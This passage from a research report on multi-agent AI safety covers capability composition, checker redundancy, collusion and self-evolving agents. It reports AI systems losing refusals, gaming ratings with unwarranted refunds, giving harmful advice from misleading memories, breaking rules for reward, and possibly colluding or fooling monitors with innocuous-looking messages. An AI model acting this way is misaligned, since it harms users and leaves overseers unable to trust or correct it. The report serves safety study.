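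A rubber band stretched like this reaches at least the better agent's score on every spoke. But if safety only means staying below a limit on each spoke, one agent with the group's combined profile would be just as safe as the group. So the drawing supports giving a system no more ability than its task requires. The only reason it gives so far to split that ability between agents is that a company can choose different specialists for each task, while a general model has all its abilities available for every task.

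The band can also extend beyond both agents' scores. On a plot with six spokes, scores of 0.9 on two spokes put the band at 0.45 on the spoke between them, even if both agents score only 0.2 there. Rearranging the spokes would therefore change the group's scores.

Hyland and colleagues caution that their six axes are largely illustrative and that abilities may combine differently depending on the context and the kind of resource, so they do not claim that the drawing is accurate. They think a key remaining step is to find axes that matter and that designers can control. They also want an "algebra of agent composition", a theory that predicts what a group can do from what its members can do and how they interact. This prediction is hardest when a harm requires several abilities at once, which is also when splitting those abilities among agents could help most.

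### An illustration with two skills

In this invented example, agent A scores 0.9 at programming and 0.2 at persuasion, and agent B scores the reverse. A certain fraud requires convincing fake software and a convincing sales pitch. It takes a score of at least 0.8 in both skills, so neither agent can commit it alone.

Suppose the group can reach only mixtures of its members, perhaps because it gives each job whole to one agent, or because the agents settle every disagreement by meeting in the middle. If agent A has weight $\lambda$ in the mixture, the group's scores are

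$$(0.2 + 0.7\lambda,\ \ 0.9 - 0.7\lambda).$$

The two scores always add up to 1.1, but the fraud requires a total of 1.6, so no mixture can carry it out. The most balanced mixture reaches only 0.55 on each skill.

If the group can instead split a job and give each part to the agent that is better at it, the group scores 0.9 on both skills and the fraud becomes possible, even though the agents and their limits have not changed.

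Real groups probably lose some of their score when one agent hands work to another. If they lose a fraction $\delta$, the group reaches $0.9(1-\delta)$ on each skill. The fraud becomes impossible once $\delta$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. A useful job that needs 0.7 on both skills remains possible until $\delta$ exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. The group is therefore both useful and safe only if the loss lies between 11% and 22%. Nobody can work out that loss from the agents' individual scores, so somebody has to measure it in the group, and again after every upgrade, since an upgrade that cut the loss from 15% to 10% would make the fraud possible.

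### How groups combine their abilities in practice

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four different language models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In one version, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on the question. They also calculated how a team would score if it always used the best member for each question, which corresponds to the more dangerous rule in the illustration. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

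| | MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (science) | SimpleQA (short facts) | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | MATH-500 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Team | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Team told who the expert is | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| Best member for each question | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

Left to themselves, the teams did no better than their best member, and clearly worse in mathematics. With only 100 questions, differences of a point or two mean little. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28%, one point below the best single model. Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1% because they compare the team with perfect selection, which would score 47.5%.

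The rise from 28% to 36% on that exam is the more important result for safety. The same four models answered the same questions, and the only difference was that they had information about whose answers to rely on. An orchestrator that could work this out would have much the same effect, so a group can become more capable without any change to its members.

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams tasks from psychology experiments on human groups. In one, the team imagines a crash landing on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how much they would help it survive. One agent received expert reasoning about all the items. The other agents often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own, even when they knew who the expert was, and the team's error was about 80% larger than the expert's. This result is close to the mixture rule, but it comes from two small, now dated models, Claude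 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Another task more closely resembles the compartments of a bounded system. Teams had to rank candidates in a student election, and each agent held hidden information about one candidate. Teams that weren't told who knew what made errors 66% larger than the expert baseline. Telling them cut the excess to 17%, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so they largely put the separated information back together. They did not manage this in the two survival tasks, where the excess stayed above 40%.

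The agents in these experiments talked to each other, but in *OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) seven small models answered independently and a rule then chose among their answers. On MATH-500, at least one model was right on 85.4% of the questions, and the best rule tested scored 79.4%. On GPQA, the figures were 78.5% and 43.3%. Adding models kept raising the chance that at least one was right, but the score after selection usually peaked with three or four models because the additional ones also supported wrong answers.

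Most of the GPQA gap may be luck rather than unused ability. Each question has four answer choices, so at least one of seven models guessing independently would pick the right one about 87% of the time. The gap on MATH-500, where models have to produce their own answers, is better evidence of unused ability, and it is much smaller.

For some harms, however, choosing the right answer is easy. An attacker who wants to break into a computer can try each suggestion and see which one works. The group then benefits from its best member without needing a good rule for selecting that member. Tests on exam questions may therefore underestimate what a group can do when it can check its own results.

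How well a group combines its abilities also depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the last, all four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Groups also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task.

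Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. A company could use such a model to choose a design, but its predictions would be weak evidence that a group will stay below a dangerous level of ability.

None of these studies measured harm, and most of the agents in them were general models with no deliberate restrictions. But the studies make it implausible that the abilities of individual agents combine by the same rule in every group. To learn which rule applies to its system, a company would have to test the whole group on forbidden tasks as well as useful ones, using the best method it can find for assigning work to the agents.

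### When the useful skill is the dangerous one

Measuring composition helps only if useful work requires less skill than harm does. If a useful job in the illustration needed 0.8 on both skills, there would be no safe range. Hyland and colleagues concede that some useful skills are also dangerous. For example, an agent that finds security flaws in its owner's software has the skill to find them in anyone else's.

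They reply that the stages of a harmful act should be separated, and that high-risk work should also have monitoring, outside verification and human oversight. This reply is convincing for the security agent. The company can give the agent a copy of the company's code, no network connection, and one engineer to report to, so the agent would lack the access it needs to attack anyone else.

The reply fails when the agent's output is itself harmful. A fraudulent letter or a recipe for a poison is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has it, even if that person is outside the group. The only remaining safeguard is to control what leaves the system, which requires a checker that can recognise dangerous text.

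Hyland and colleagues also leave open whether competence at one task implies competence at another that requires similar resources. If it does, useful and harmful skills that can't be separated would at least be easier to measure, because a group's results on useful work would indicate how well it could do the harmful version.

### The orchestrator as a new monolith

The simplest way to divide work well is to give one agent all the information and let it command the rest, but that would recreate the general system that Hyland and colleagues set out to avoid.

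An orchestrator can be less capable than some of the agents it directs. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, that directs much larger ones, including GPT-5. An orchestrator can also work with limited information. In *SAGE* (2026), it receives only the names of the available agents and their actions when it breaks down a request, and another model plans the individual tool calls. With two mid-sized open models in different roles, the system performed about as well as it did with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

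These designs limit the orchestrator's skill or information, but its authority is harder to limit. An orchestrator that has never opened a customer file can still tell one agent to summarise the file and another to email the summary. Limiting its authority means limiting what it can get the other agents to do, so they must be able to refuse its requests. For instance, a document reader might accept requests only about the customer named in the current job, whoever sends them.

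Hyland and colleagues suggest orchestrators with narrow mandates, several independent orchestrators that check each other, open rules for assigning tasks, and referral to people or certified systems when a decision affects safety. Fixed rules for assigning tasks are the most dependable of these for routine work, because ordinary software can apply them. They are least useful for unfamiliar work, where someone has to decide how to divide the job. Independent orchestrators would handle unfamiliar work better, but if two run on the same model, the same trick may work on both.

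Hyland and colleagues also consider spreading orchestration across several agents or institutions. Removing the centre altogether can let more errors through, though. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under central coordination. They attribute the difference to the centre checking results before combining them. A separate checker that can reject work but cannot assign it might provide much of this benefit with far less power.

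Even a well-limited orchestrator controls only the work that passes through it. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to find skills through public directories and markets as well. If the document reader can also message agents outside the company, it can get help that its designers withheld, and the planner may have no record of the exchange.

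## Does a group of agents catch its own errors?

Bounded systems depend heavily on agents that check other agents. A verifier approves messages, a checker rejects bad work, and independent orchestrators compare their decisions. Hyland and colleagues count redundancy, where several components do the same job, among the strengths of firms and living organisms. They suggest that even identical agents may do better by voting. Whether voting helps depends mostly on how independent the agents' mistakes are.

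### Why three checkers should beat one

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic argument, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters must choose between two answers, and each picks the right one with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

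Suppose the company in the running example replaces its one checker with three, each of which makes the wrong decision on 10% of jobs. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. But now suppose that on 5% of jobs something misleads all the checkers at once. If each still errs on 10% of jobs overall, it must err on about 5.3% of the remaining jobs. The majority is then wrong with a probability of

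$$0.05 + 0.95\,(3 \times 0.053^2 \times 0.947 + 0.053^3) \approx 0.058.$$

Adding more checkers barely helps after that, because they all fail on the same 5% of jobs.

| Number of checkers | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if all err together on 5% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

To find out which column describes its checkers, the company has to give them all the same jobs and see whether they make mistakes on the same ones. Testing them one at a time would not show this, since each checker scores 90% in both columns.

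If the company minds releasing bad work more than delaying good work, it can let any one checker veto a job. If each of three checkers independently misses 10% of bad jobs, all three will miss a given bad job only 0.1% of the time. But if each also independently rejects 10% of good jobs, they will together veto about 27% of good jobs. A veto also doesn't help with errors that none of the checkers can detect.

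Checkers can miss the same error because they run on the same model or because they receive the same information. In the earlier billing error, three checkers that compared the bill with the reader's summary would all have missed that the contract was a draft, however good they were. Reid and colleagues list this limited perspective, in which each agent decides on incomplete information, among the risks of groups. A checker that opened the original contract could notice the problem, but it would need access to customer files, which a bounded design is meant to restrict. One compromise is to let a checker read the originals but send out only "approve" or "reject", which leaves very little room for a leak.

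### A million moves without a mistake

Splitting the work and voting on each part can be very reliable when the task is suitable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Leading language models of the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always failed with more. Even a model that gets 99.9% of moves right makes an average of one mistake per thousand moves.

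Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a new agent. The agent receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. It sees nothing of the moves before that, so confusion can't build up in its context. Several agents answer the same question, and MAKER keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

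$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of three raises this to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation needed rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER made every move correctly. Its agents were about as limited as an agent can be, yet together they solved a puzzle that no single model had solved. But the puzzle suited the method unusually well.

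The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The positions of the disks are all the next agent needs to know. The strategy allows only one right move at each step, so ordinary software can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. The researchers could also look up the right answers in advance and measure the error rate before they paid for the full run. Few companies could do any of this for a contract dispute. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether language models could carry out a very long task, and left tasks that need new ideas to later work.

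Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But some errors were shared. The system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When the researchers counted those answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

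A single step on which most agents favoured the same wrong answer could have ruined the run. If each agent chooses the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the right move wins only 23% of the time, which is worse than asking one agent. Such steps are probably common in ordinary work. For example, a contract clause that misleads one agent will often mislead the next.

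Meyerson and colleagues also expect this kind of system to be safer. Each agent has a small, clearly defined job that people can isolate and audit, and they expect that several independent agents working on each step would find it harder to collude. They did not test these claims.

### Groups that divide the work without repeating it

MAKER both splits the task and repeats each part. Many groups only split it, which creates more chances for error. If four agents each do part of a job with a 10% chance of error, and nobody checks the parts, the finished job has a 34% chance of containing an error.

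*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation. If errors are independent and a single wrong part spoils the result, a group of $n$ unchecked agents fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. A coordinator that catches some errors lowers that figure. In the example with four agents, a coordinator that caught three quarters of the errors would reduce the failure rate to 9.6%, about the same as for one agent. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that an agent doing a quarter of the job makes errors as often as an agent doing all of it, when smaller parts are often easier.

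*Biological Motifs* compares its theorem with the 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold error growth that Kim and colleagues reported. Those figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, which Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the runs. Groups failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. They could not have failed 17 times as often, because single agents already failed at about half the tasks.

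The study also didn't test voting, because a program joined the "independent" agents' answers together without comparing them. In the centralised groups, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed it. In the peer-to-peer groups, all the agents debated until they reached a consensus. The table shows how much better or worse each kind of group did than a single agent with the same total computing budget.

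| Task | Independent agents | Central orchestrator | Peer-to-peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The independent agents did worst on all five tasks, so communication seems to help. But in financial analysis even they did 57% better than a single agent, which suggests that most of the gain there came from dividing the work. The pattern reversed on a sixth test, of command-line work, where independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and groups with an orchestrator did 19% worse. Across all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but the results varied enormously.

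The planning task shows how a group can waste its budget. To craft a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, but the agents used much of their budget on messages about the other two.

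A central orchestrator may well catch mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' statistical model gives little support to the idea that this explains why some groups scored higher. Once the model included the overhead and efficiency of coordination, the measure of error growth did not significantly help predict a group's score.

The models in the study, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old or more, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 problems per configuration. In a later revision, Kim and colleagues report that the same arrangements worked relatively better or worse with newer models. The effect of using a group will probably keep depending on the task, even if the percentages change.

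### How discussion can make the answer worse

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts study runs of seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three broad categories: poor specification of the task or roles, agents failing to coordinate, and inadequate checking of the result. They developed this classification from 150 records of runs, and the conference version of the paper describes more than 1,600 labelled records. Annotators agreed closely on how to apply it, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

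Checking failures are thus common enough to need their own category, even though designers often included a checking agent. Cemri and colleagues also found that groups often gained very little over single agents on popular benchmarks. But they studied models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and better models may avoid some of these mistakes.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medicine, coding, finance and ethics. In most of them, agents did not recover from an error or decided badly between competing answers. Mistakes confined to the first round mattered less. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Agents agreed too early, ignored dissent, and sometimes dropped a correct answer because only a minority held it.

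This is what we would expect if discussion makes errors less independent. Suppose two of three agents start with the right answer and the third is confident in a wrong one. A vote before any discussion gives the right answer. If the third agent first persuades one of the others, the vote gives the wrong answer, which may look more reliable than it is because the agents have discussed it. Pappu and colleagues' teams drifted towards compromise, which is a similar weakness. Agents can also copy one another's rule-breaking, and a vote will not expose it if they have all picked up the same habit.

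Pitre and colleagues studied only discussions that failed, so their results don't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer. They recommend keeping minority answers in view, verifying the evidence, and checking for uncorrected errors before the group settles on a result. The company could also collect each checker's decision before any of them sees the others', and refer split decisions to a person. MAKER's agents never discussed their answers.

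Errors also travel down a chain when agents do different jobs. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports an audit of 824 logs in which annotators examined every message between agents. Most errors came from agents that did their part badly or passed on unclear or incomplete information, and a single error could make the whole task fail. According to the paper's subtitle, multi-agent systems "need to ask". Strict forms make this difficult in a bounded system. If the reader's form has only a date, a currency and an amount, the planner can't ask whether the contract is final unless the designers add a field for questions.

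Studies of conversations also miss many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected cases from research papers and from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and sorted them into 65 types. About two thirds of the cases fell into types with no counterpart among Cemri and colleagues' 14 kinds of failure. When the researchers examined 50 of the GitHub cases individually, they judged that 39 did not fit any of the 14, although this agreed with the comparison by type in only 36 of the 50. The exact proportion is therefore uncertain, but agents added to check the conversation would probably still miss many failures in the surrounding software.

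### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using checkers from different developers could reduce shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues used one model throughout, but they expect errors to be less correlated among more varied agents. However, most large language models learn from much of the same text, so several may have learned a misconception that is common on the web.

The scores of Pappu and colleagues' four-model teams allow a rough estimate of how much the models' errors overlap. On MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the best single model was wrong on 13.5% of questions, and all four models were wrong on 8.2%. So when the best model erred, all three others also erred about 61% of the time. If errors were independent, each of those three would have to be wrong on about 85% of all questions for this to happen, and they were almost certainly much better than that. On the other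 four tests, the overlap ranged from 51% to 79%.

Shared training data is only one possible explanation. Some questions are hard, and any set of models will tend to fail on them together. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Whatever the cause, four different models provide much less protection than four independent voters would under the jury theorem.

This does more damage when the models all give the same wrong answer, because the company then sees a unanimous vote. If four models give four different wrong answers, there is no majority, and the company can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. The overlap in the scores doesn't show which of these happened. In Zhang and Yao's experiments, at least, the extra models did add support to wrong answers.

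A company can make its checks more independent by using some that do not rely on a language model's judgement. A short program can add up the items on a bill, a database can confirm that a customer exists, and tests can check the coder's program. These checks can also fail, but rarely for the same reasons as a language model. They are of little use for judging matters such as whether a clause is fair. For those, a human reviewer may be the only checker whose errors differ much from the models'.

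### Could the checkers work together against people?

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. If agents have goals of their own, checkers might also knowingly approve harmful work. Some writers on AI safety have thought that very capable systems would inevitably collude in this way, making it pointless to use one to check another.

Drexler disputed this in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that collusion is difficult when it needs many participants and any one of them can expose it. It is harder still if the participants have different histories and opposing objectives, can communicate only through narrow channels, face one-off decisions, and don't know what circumstances they share. He thought good engineering would produce most of these conditions anyway, because developers want several competing proposals, critics that look for faults in them, and fixed models that don't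 carry memories between problems.

This argument, like the jury theorem, relies on the agents deciding independently. Suppose ten checkers see evidence of a harmful plan and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 11% if they decide independently, but 80% if they are copies of one model that always reach the same decision. Drexler accepted that copies need special care, and said that for some purposes a designer should count several copies as a single source of information.

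The standard reply is that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they would all benefit, even if their goals differed. Two systems that each want to control the future might both prefer an even chance of controlling it to being shut down by people, which would give them a reason to work together until people were no longer a threat. If they could also predict each other's reasoning, each could cooperate on the condition that the other did. People could not join such a bargain, because they understand the systems too poorly to know whether the systems would keep their promises.

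Developers might be able to prevent this by giving two systems exactly opposite goals, so that whatever helps one harms the other, but critics say nobody can yet set a model's goals that precisely. They also object to building AIs to catch each other's deceptions, because such systems must be good at thinking about minds and deception, the very skills a developer might prefer to withhold from a powerful system. This objection is serious for bounded designs, which try to keep dangerous skills out of individual agents but also rely on checkers that can recognise deception.

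Drexler argued that *some* arrangements of capable systems would prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. But a company needs to know whether its own arrangement prevents collusion, and his claim is little help if nobody can tell which arrangements do. The standard reply to Drexler is also incomplete, because it assumes that the systems have enough information about each other to strike a bargain, and his proposal is meant to deny them that information.

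For the agents companies use now, limits on knowledge and communication matter more than how a hypothetical superintelligence would behave. Agents have few opportunities to plan together if they start each task with an empty memory and exchange only short forms. They have many more if they share a drive and write freely to each other, and they could in principle coordinate through messages that look ordinary to a monitor. Agents have already cooperated against their instructions in some cases, so designers can't assume that collusion requires superhuman intelligence.

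A company can test for some of this by planting obvious violations in the work and recording which checkers report them. If the checkers fail to report the same violations more often than chance would predict, adding more of the same checkers will help little. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a capable agent might recognise a planted violation and report it while staying silent about a real one.

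## What happens when agents change themselves in use?

When a company tests its agents, it learns how they behave that day. If the agents keep learning at work, the test result gradually goes out of date. An agent does a job, receives feedback such as a customer's rating or a program crash, and saves something that affects how it does later jobs. This can happen without an attacker and without anyone at the company changing the system.

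### Four places where a change can persist

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four pathways according to which part of the agent changes. It calls a harmful outcome "misevolution", but unlike evolution, none of the four pathways requires copying or selection. In this report's terms, they are forms of self-adaptation that lead to drift.

**A model can be retrained on its own output.** It invents practice tasks, attempts them and checks its answers, for instance by running the code it wrote. Training then adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. The change stays in the weights, where nobody can read it, so people will notice it only if they repeat the safety tests on the new version. They can undo it if they kept a copy of the old weights.

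**Accumulated memory.** The agent stores a summary of each job and how it went. When a similar job arrives, software finds a few relevant entries and adds them to the model's instructions. The weights stay the same, but the model now responds to different text. Anyone with access to the store can read and delete the entries. However, an entry such as "customers who got refunds gave us five stars" may be true and easy to overlook.

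An agent can change itself by **writing or adopting tools**. The company's coder, for example, might write a program to unpack a supplier's files and save it for next time, or download an existing one. The change persists as code that a security engineer can scan, but the manager who asked for the files sees only the unpacked files.

A search program can revise the agents' workflow by trying different arrangements of the work, such as three attempts at each job instead of one, and keeping whichever scores best. The new arrangement is saved as code or settings, which an engineer can compare with the previous version. Each step may look sensible, though, so a problem may appear only when someone runs the whole arrangement on safety tests.

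### What the misevolution study measured

Shao and colleagues tested agents before and after each kind of change. For retraining, they used four models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and solves them. The models' share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models were also given 160 requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen. After retraining, the number of requests refused fell from 50 to 1 for one model and from 52 to 8 for the other.

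The practice problems contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues also used the problems that one model had solved correctly to train a fresh copy of it by plain imitation. The share of its responses that were safe fell from 70.5% to about 52%, compared with a fall to 63.5% under the original method. Training on harmless work can evidently weaken a model's refusals, although this comparison does not show why.

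After retraining, an agent that operates a computer completed 55.3% of a set of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%. It also became much better at ordinary tasks, with its success rate in one code editor rising from 13.0% to 40.5%. Some of the increase in unsafe completions may therefore reflect a greater ability to finish tasks, including harmful ones. But the agent also began to carry out instructions it used to refuse and click on fraudulent websites it used to avoid.

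A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, refused 159 of 160 malicious requests. It then spent three rounds fixing software bugs and storing in memory the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its instructions, it refused 87 of the 160 requests and fully complied with 33.

A further memory test used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote histories in which a bad action had earned high ratings, then gave the agent a new request. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had pleased earlier patients. Across seven models, agents took the harmful action an average of 71.8% of the time, and never took it without the memory. The models differed widely. In a run that people also scored, the automatic judge counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 from GPT-5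 and 39 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the gunshot patient to hospital, reasoning that the poor ratings for such advice must have come from people without emergencies.

Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the test measures what models do with a misleading memory but not how often ordinary work produces one. They also let an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, build up its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour was steady for about 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and soon began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. One simulation cannot show how common such sudden changes are, but a company that tests its agents every quarter could miss one.

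To test how agents make and reuse tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to create a tool, and the second made a carelessly written tool dangerous. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks an archive, then later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, about half because the tool was faulty and the rest because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The researchers give no comparable figure for agents that write new code for every job, so some of these failures may be due to poor programming and have little to do with reuse. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. When shown popular software projects with hidden malicious code, the most careful of six models refused to adopt them only 7.3% of the time.

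The workflow experiment started with one model answering each coding problem once. After 20 rounds of optimisation, the best arrangement made three attempts and then picked one. Accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Simple arithmetic can account for most of that fall. Suppose each attempt still refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the picker always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens with a probability of

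$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

This explanation is only rough, because real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. But it shows that a workflow can lose most of its refusals even when the model inside it is just as likely to refuse each attempt as before. Repeated attempts, which made MAKER so reliable on the Towers of Hanoi, can make a system less safe if the rule for choosing among them favours the most complete answer.

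Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They gave a retrained model brief safety training, told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only, and told the picker in the workflow to avoid harmful answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
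| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals of malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals of malicious code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these remedies restored the original level. Adding the instruction about memories did not reduce the share of bugs the agent fixed, which stayed at 60% in a sample of 50. For downloaded tools, a warning to look for unsafe code worked much better, raising the best model's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%, but the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose an automatic scan before the agent saves a tool and another check before it reuses one, but they did not test this.

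### Is ordinary experience enough?

The coding agent may have refused less simply because its instructions had become longer, since long inputs can distract a language model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using seven models with frozen weights. The agents built up memories from harmless web and household tasks, and then received harmful requests. For five of the models, the researchers also ran a control in which they replaced the memories with extra description of the same length.

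On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% of requests at first, 51% with memories and 38% with the padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. So the content of the memories mattered much more than their length. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases that had turned unsafe and found that the memories mostly showed the agent how to proceed with a task, and hardly ever when to stop. Adding more of these harmless memories to the instructions made GPT-4o less safe, and the decline did not reverse in runs of up to 800 steps.

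Zhao and colleagues' result is stronger than the one from the invented histories because nobody arranged rewards for bad behaviour. But the effects were often modest. On a second set of web tasks, for example, the share of harmful requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out rose from 34.6% to 37.7%.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline when Qwen, Gemma and Llama models are retrained. Under two self-training methods, refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points over 500 steps and settled at around 70–75%.

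*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these follow-up studies. GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each assistant could revise either its operating instructions, its memory or its tools, while a paired copy could revise nothing. The assistants that could change themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their paired copies failed none.

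That contrast greatly overstates the underlying difference. The researchers started with tests that the unchanging assistant passed, then repeatedly rewrote them to find versions that only the changing one failed. This method almost guaranteed the unchanging assistant a score near zero. Across all 3,435 versions they tried, the changing assistants failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanging ones 833 times (24%). The search method biases even this comparison towards finding a difference. The problem has clearly not disappeared in 2026 models, but most of the failures in the full set would probably have occurred without self-adaptation.

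Some of the failures would be hard for a manager to foresee. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, so the tool would expose them in any later task that didn't include that request. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning before the model acted. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the assistant had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

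### When breaking a rule pays

In the studies by Zhao and Das and their colleagues, agents became less safe as a side effect of trying to do good work. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested what happens when breaking a rule brings a better reward every time. In one of their 16 scenarios, a baker must buy flour only from Store A, but Store B is cheaper. In each scenario, an agent chose six times, and each time its instructions included all its earlier choices and rewards.

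The researchers first trained some copies of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to follow the rules. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer one answer from each pair. The other, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model produce several answers and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The table gives the percentage of 64 test prompts on which each version broke the rule.

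| Model | First round | Second round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 42.2 | 46.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen with DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen with GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama, no extra training | 50.0 | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama with DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama with GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

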